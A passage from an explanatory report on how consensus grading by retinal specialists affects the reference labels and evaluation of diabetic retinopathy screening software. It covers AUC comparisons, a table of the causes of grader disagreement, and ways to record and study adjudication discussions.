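The choice of reference label also affected whether the team could detect improvements in its software. The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that the software gives a diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. For detecting mild or worse disease, sharper input images raised AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the team scored the software against the consensus, but hardly helped when it used the majority vote. A developer who had only the votes might therefore have abandoned a useful improvement.

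The project came close to the plan of buying many cheap labels and a few slow ones. It trained on about 1.67 million photographs with ordinary grades and used 3,737 with consensus grades to adjust the model's settings. Krause and colleagues credit this small set with a substantial improvement. But the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a different architecture, and the published comparisons don't isolate the effect of the consensus grades.

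### What a colleague's remark supplies

A colleague's remark can save a labeler some thinking or tell the labeler something new. If the labeler could have reached the same point alone, with the same material and more time, the improvement is part of the reasoning gain, even though somebody else did the work. Otherwise, it is part of the information gain.

Krause and colleagues had a retinal specialist assign a cause to each of the 193 differences between the ophthalmologists' majority vote and the consensus. These differences show what careful graders get wrong, though they aren't the errors that the specialists corrected in their own grades. The last column below is this report's interpretation of what a colleague could have contributed.

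| Cause | Cases | What a colleague could add |
|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 69 | Pointing to it |
| Artifact or real lesion | 39 | Familiarity with the camera |
| Microaneurysm or hemorrhage | 30 | A closer look, or a rule |
| Extent of the lesions | 26 | A closer look, or a more precise cut-off |
| Hemorrhage or not | 19 | A closer look |
| Other | 10 | Various |

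Finding a missed microaneurysm is the clearest case of reasoning, if reasoning can include looking. The microaneurysm is in the photograph, and a grader who kept looking might find it. But a grader who has already examined the photograph twice may never see it until a colleague points it out. Whether more time could replace the colleague's remark therefore depends on how much time the project would pay for.

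Artifacts are different because a grader can't always recognize them from a single image. *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* reports, from interviews with its annotators, that several marked microaneurysms were really dust on the camera lens, which appeared at identical coordinates in photographs of different patients. A grader who sees only one photograph can't make that comparison, so a colleague who knows the camera supplies information. A grader who sees the whole batch could work it out alone, so the same remark can count as reasoning under a rule that shows all the items.

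A diagnostic rule is usually information too. Some of the specialists had been referring patients with fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre of the retina, while the protocol set the limit at one. (A disc diameter is the width of the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye.) Specialists can't tell from a photograph which limit a protocol uses. They resolved the difference through discussion, but a sentence in the instructions would have taken less effort.

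Sometimes there was no rule to pass on. The existing definitions didn't settle whether a photograph with numerous hemorrhages showed moderate or severe disease, so the specialists agreed on more precise ones, and many of their disagreements disappeared. This fits neither gain very well, because it changed the question that the label answers rather than correcting an oversight or supplying a missing fact. Another panel could choose different definitions and agree among themselves just as often. A project that relies on such labels should publish the new definitions with them, since a grader who has only the old ones will keep giving labels that look like errors.

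### Keeping a record of the discussion

To tell these contributions apart afterwards, a project needs to record why each grade changed. Recent studies often keep only the grades. *Albuminuria, but not eGFR, tracks diabetic retinopathy severity and retinal ischemia* used a record sheet with fields for two graders, an adjudicator and the final consensus. Those fields show who disagreed and whose grade prevailed, but not what anyone pointed out. In *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions*, two ophthalmologists discussed their disagreements, and a senior specialist decided any that remained. A final grade from that procedure may reflect an argument that convinced everyone or only the senior specialist's view, so the record should at least note which.

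A more structured procedure can preserve some of the reasons graders change their answers. *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared face-to-face discussion with two remote versions in which specialists took turns reviewing disputed images until they agreed. In one version they assessed only the severity of the disease, and in the other they also used a rubric based on its features. If a project saved the rubric after every turn, researchers could use it to infer why a grade changed. A grader who added a hemorrhage and then raised the grade probably saw something new, while one who raised the grade without changing the features more likely adopted a different rule.

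Even a full transcript wouldn't show what the grader would have noticed without the colleague. To find out, a project could randomly assign disputed photographs to graders who look again alone, look again with the disputed spot marked, or discuss the case with a colleague, all with the same time and written definitions. All of them should know that the photograph is disputed, because knowing this may itself prompt a more careful look. Marking the spot would show how much of the benefit comes from directing attention, and any further gain from discussion would have to come from what the colleagues said about the spot. Ali and colleagues used five panels of three specialists. With that many panels, one that had not discussed a photograph could supply its reference label.
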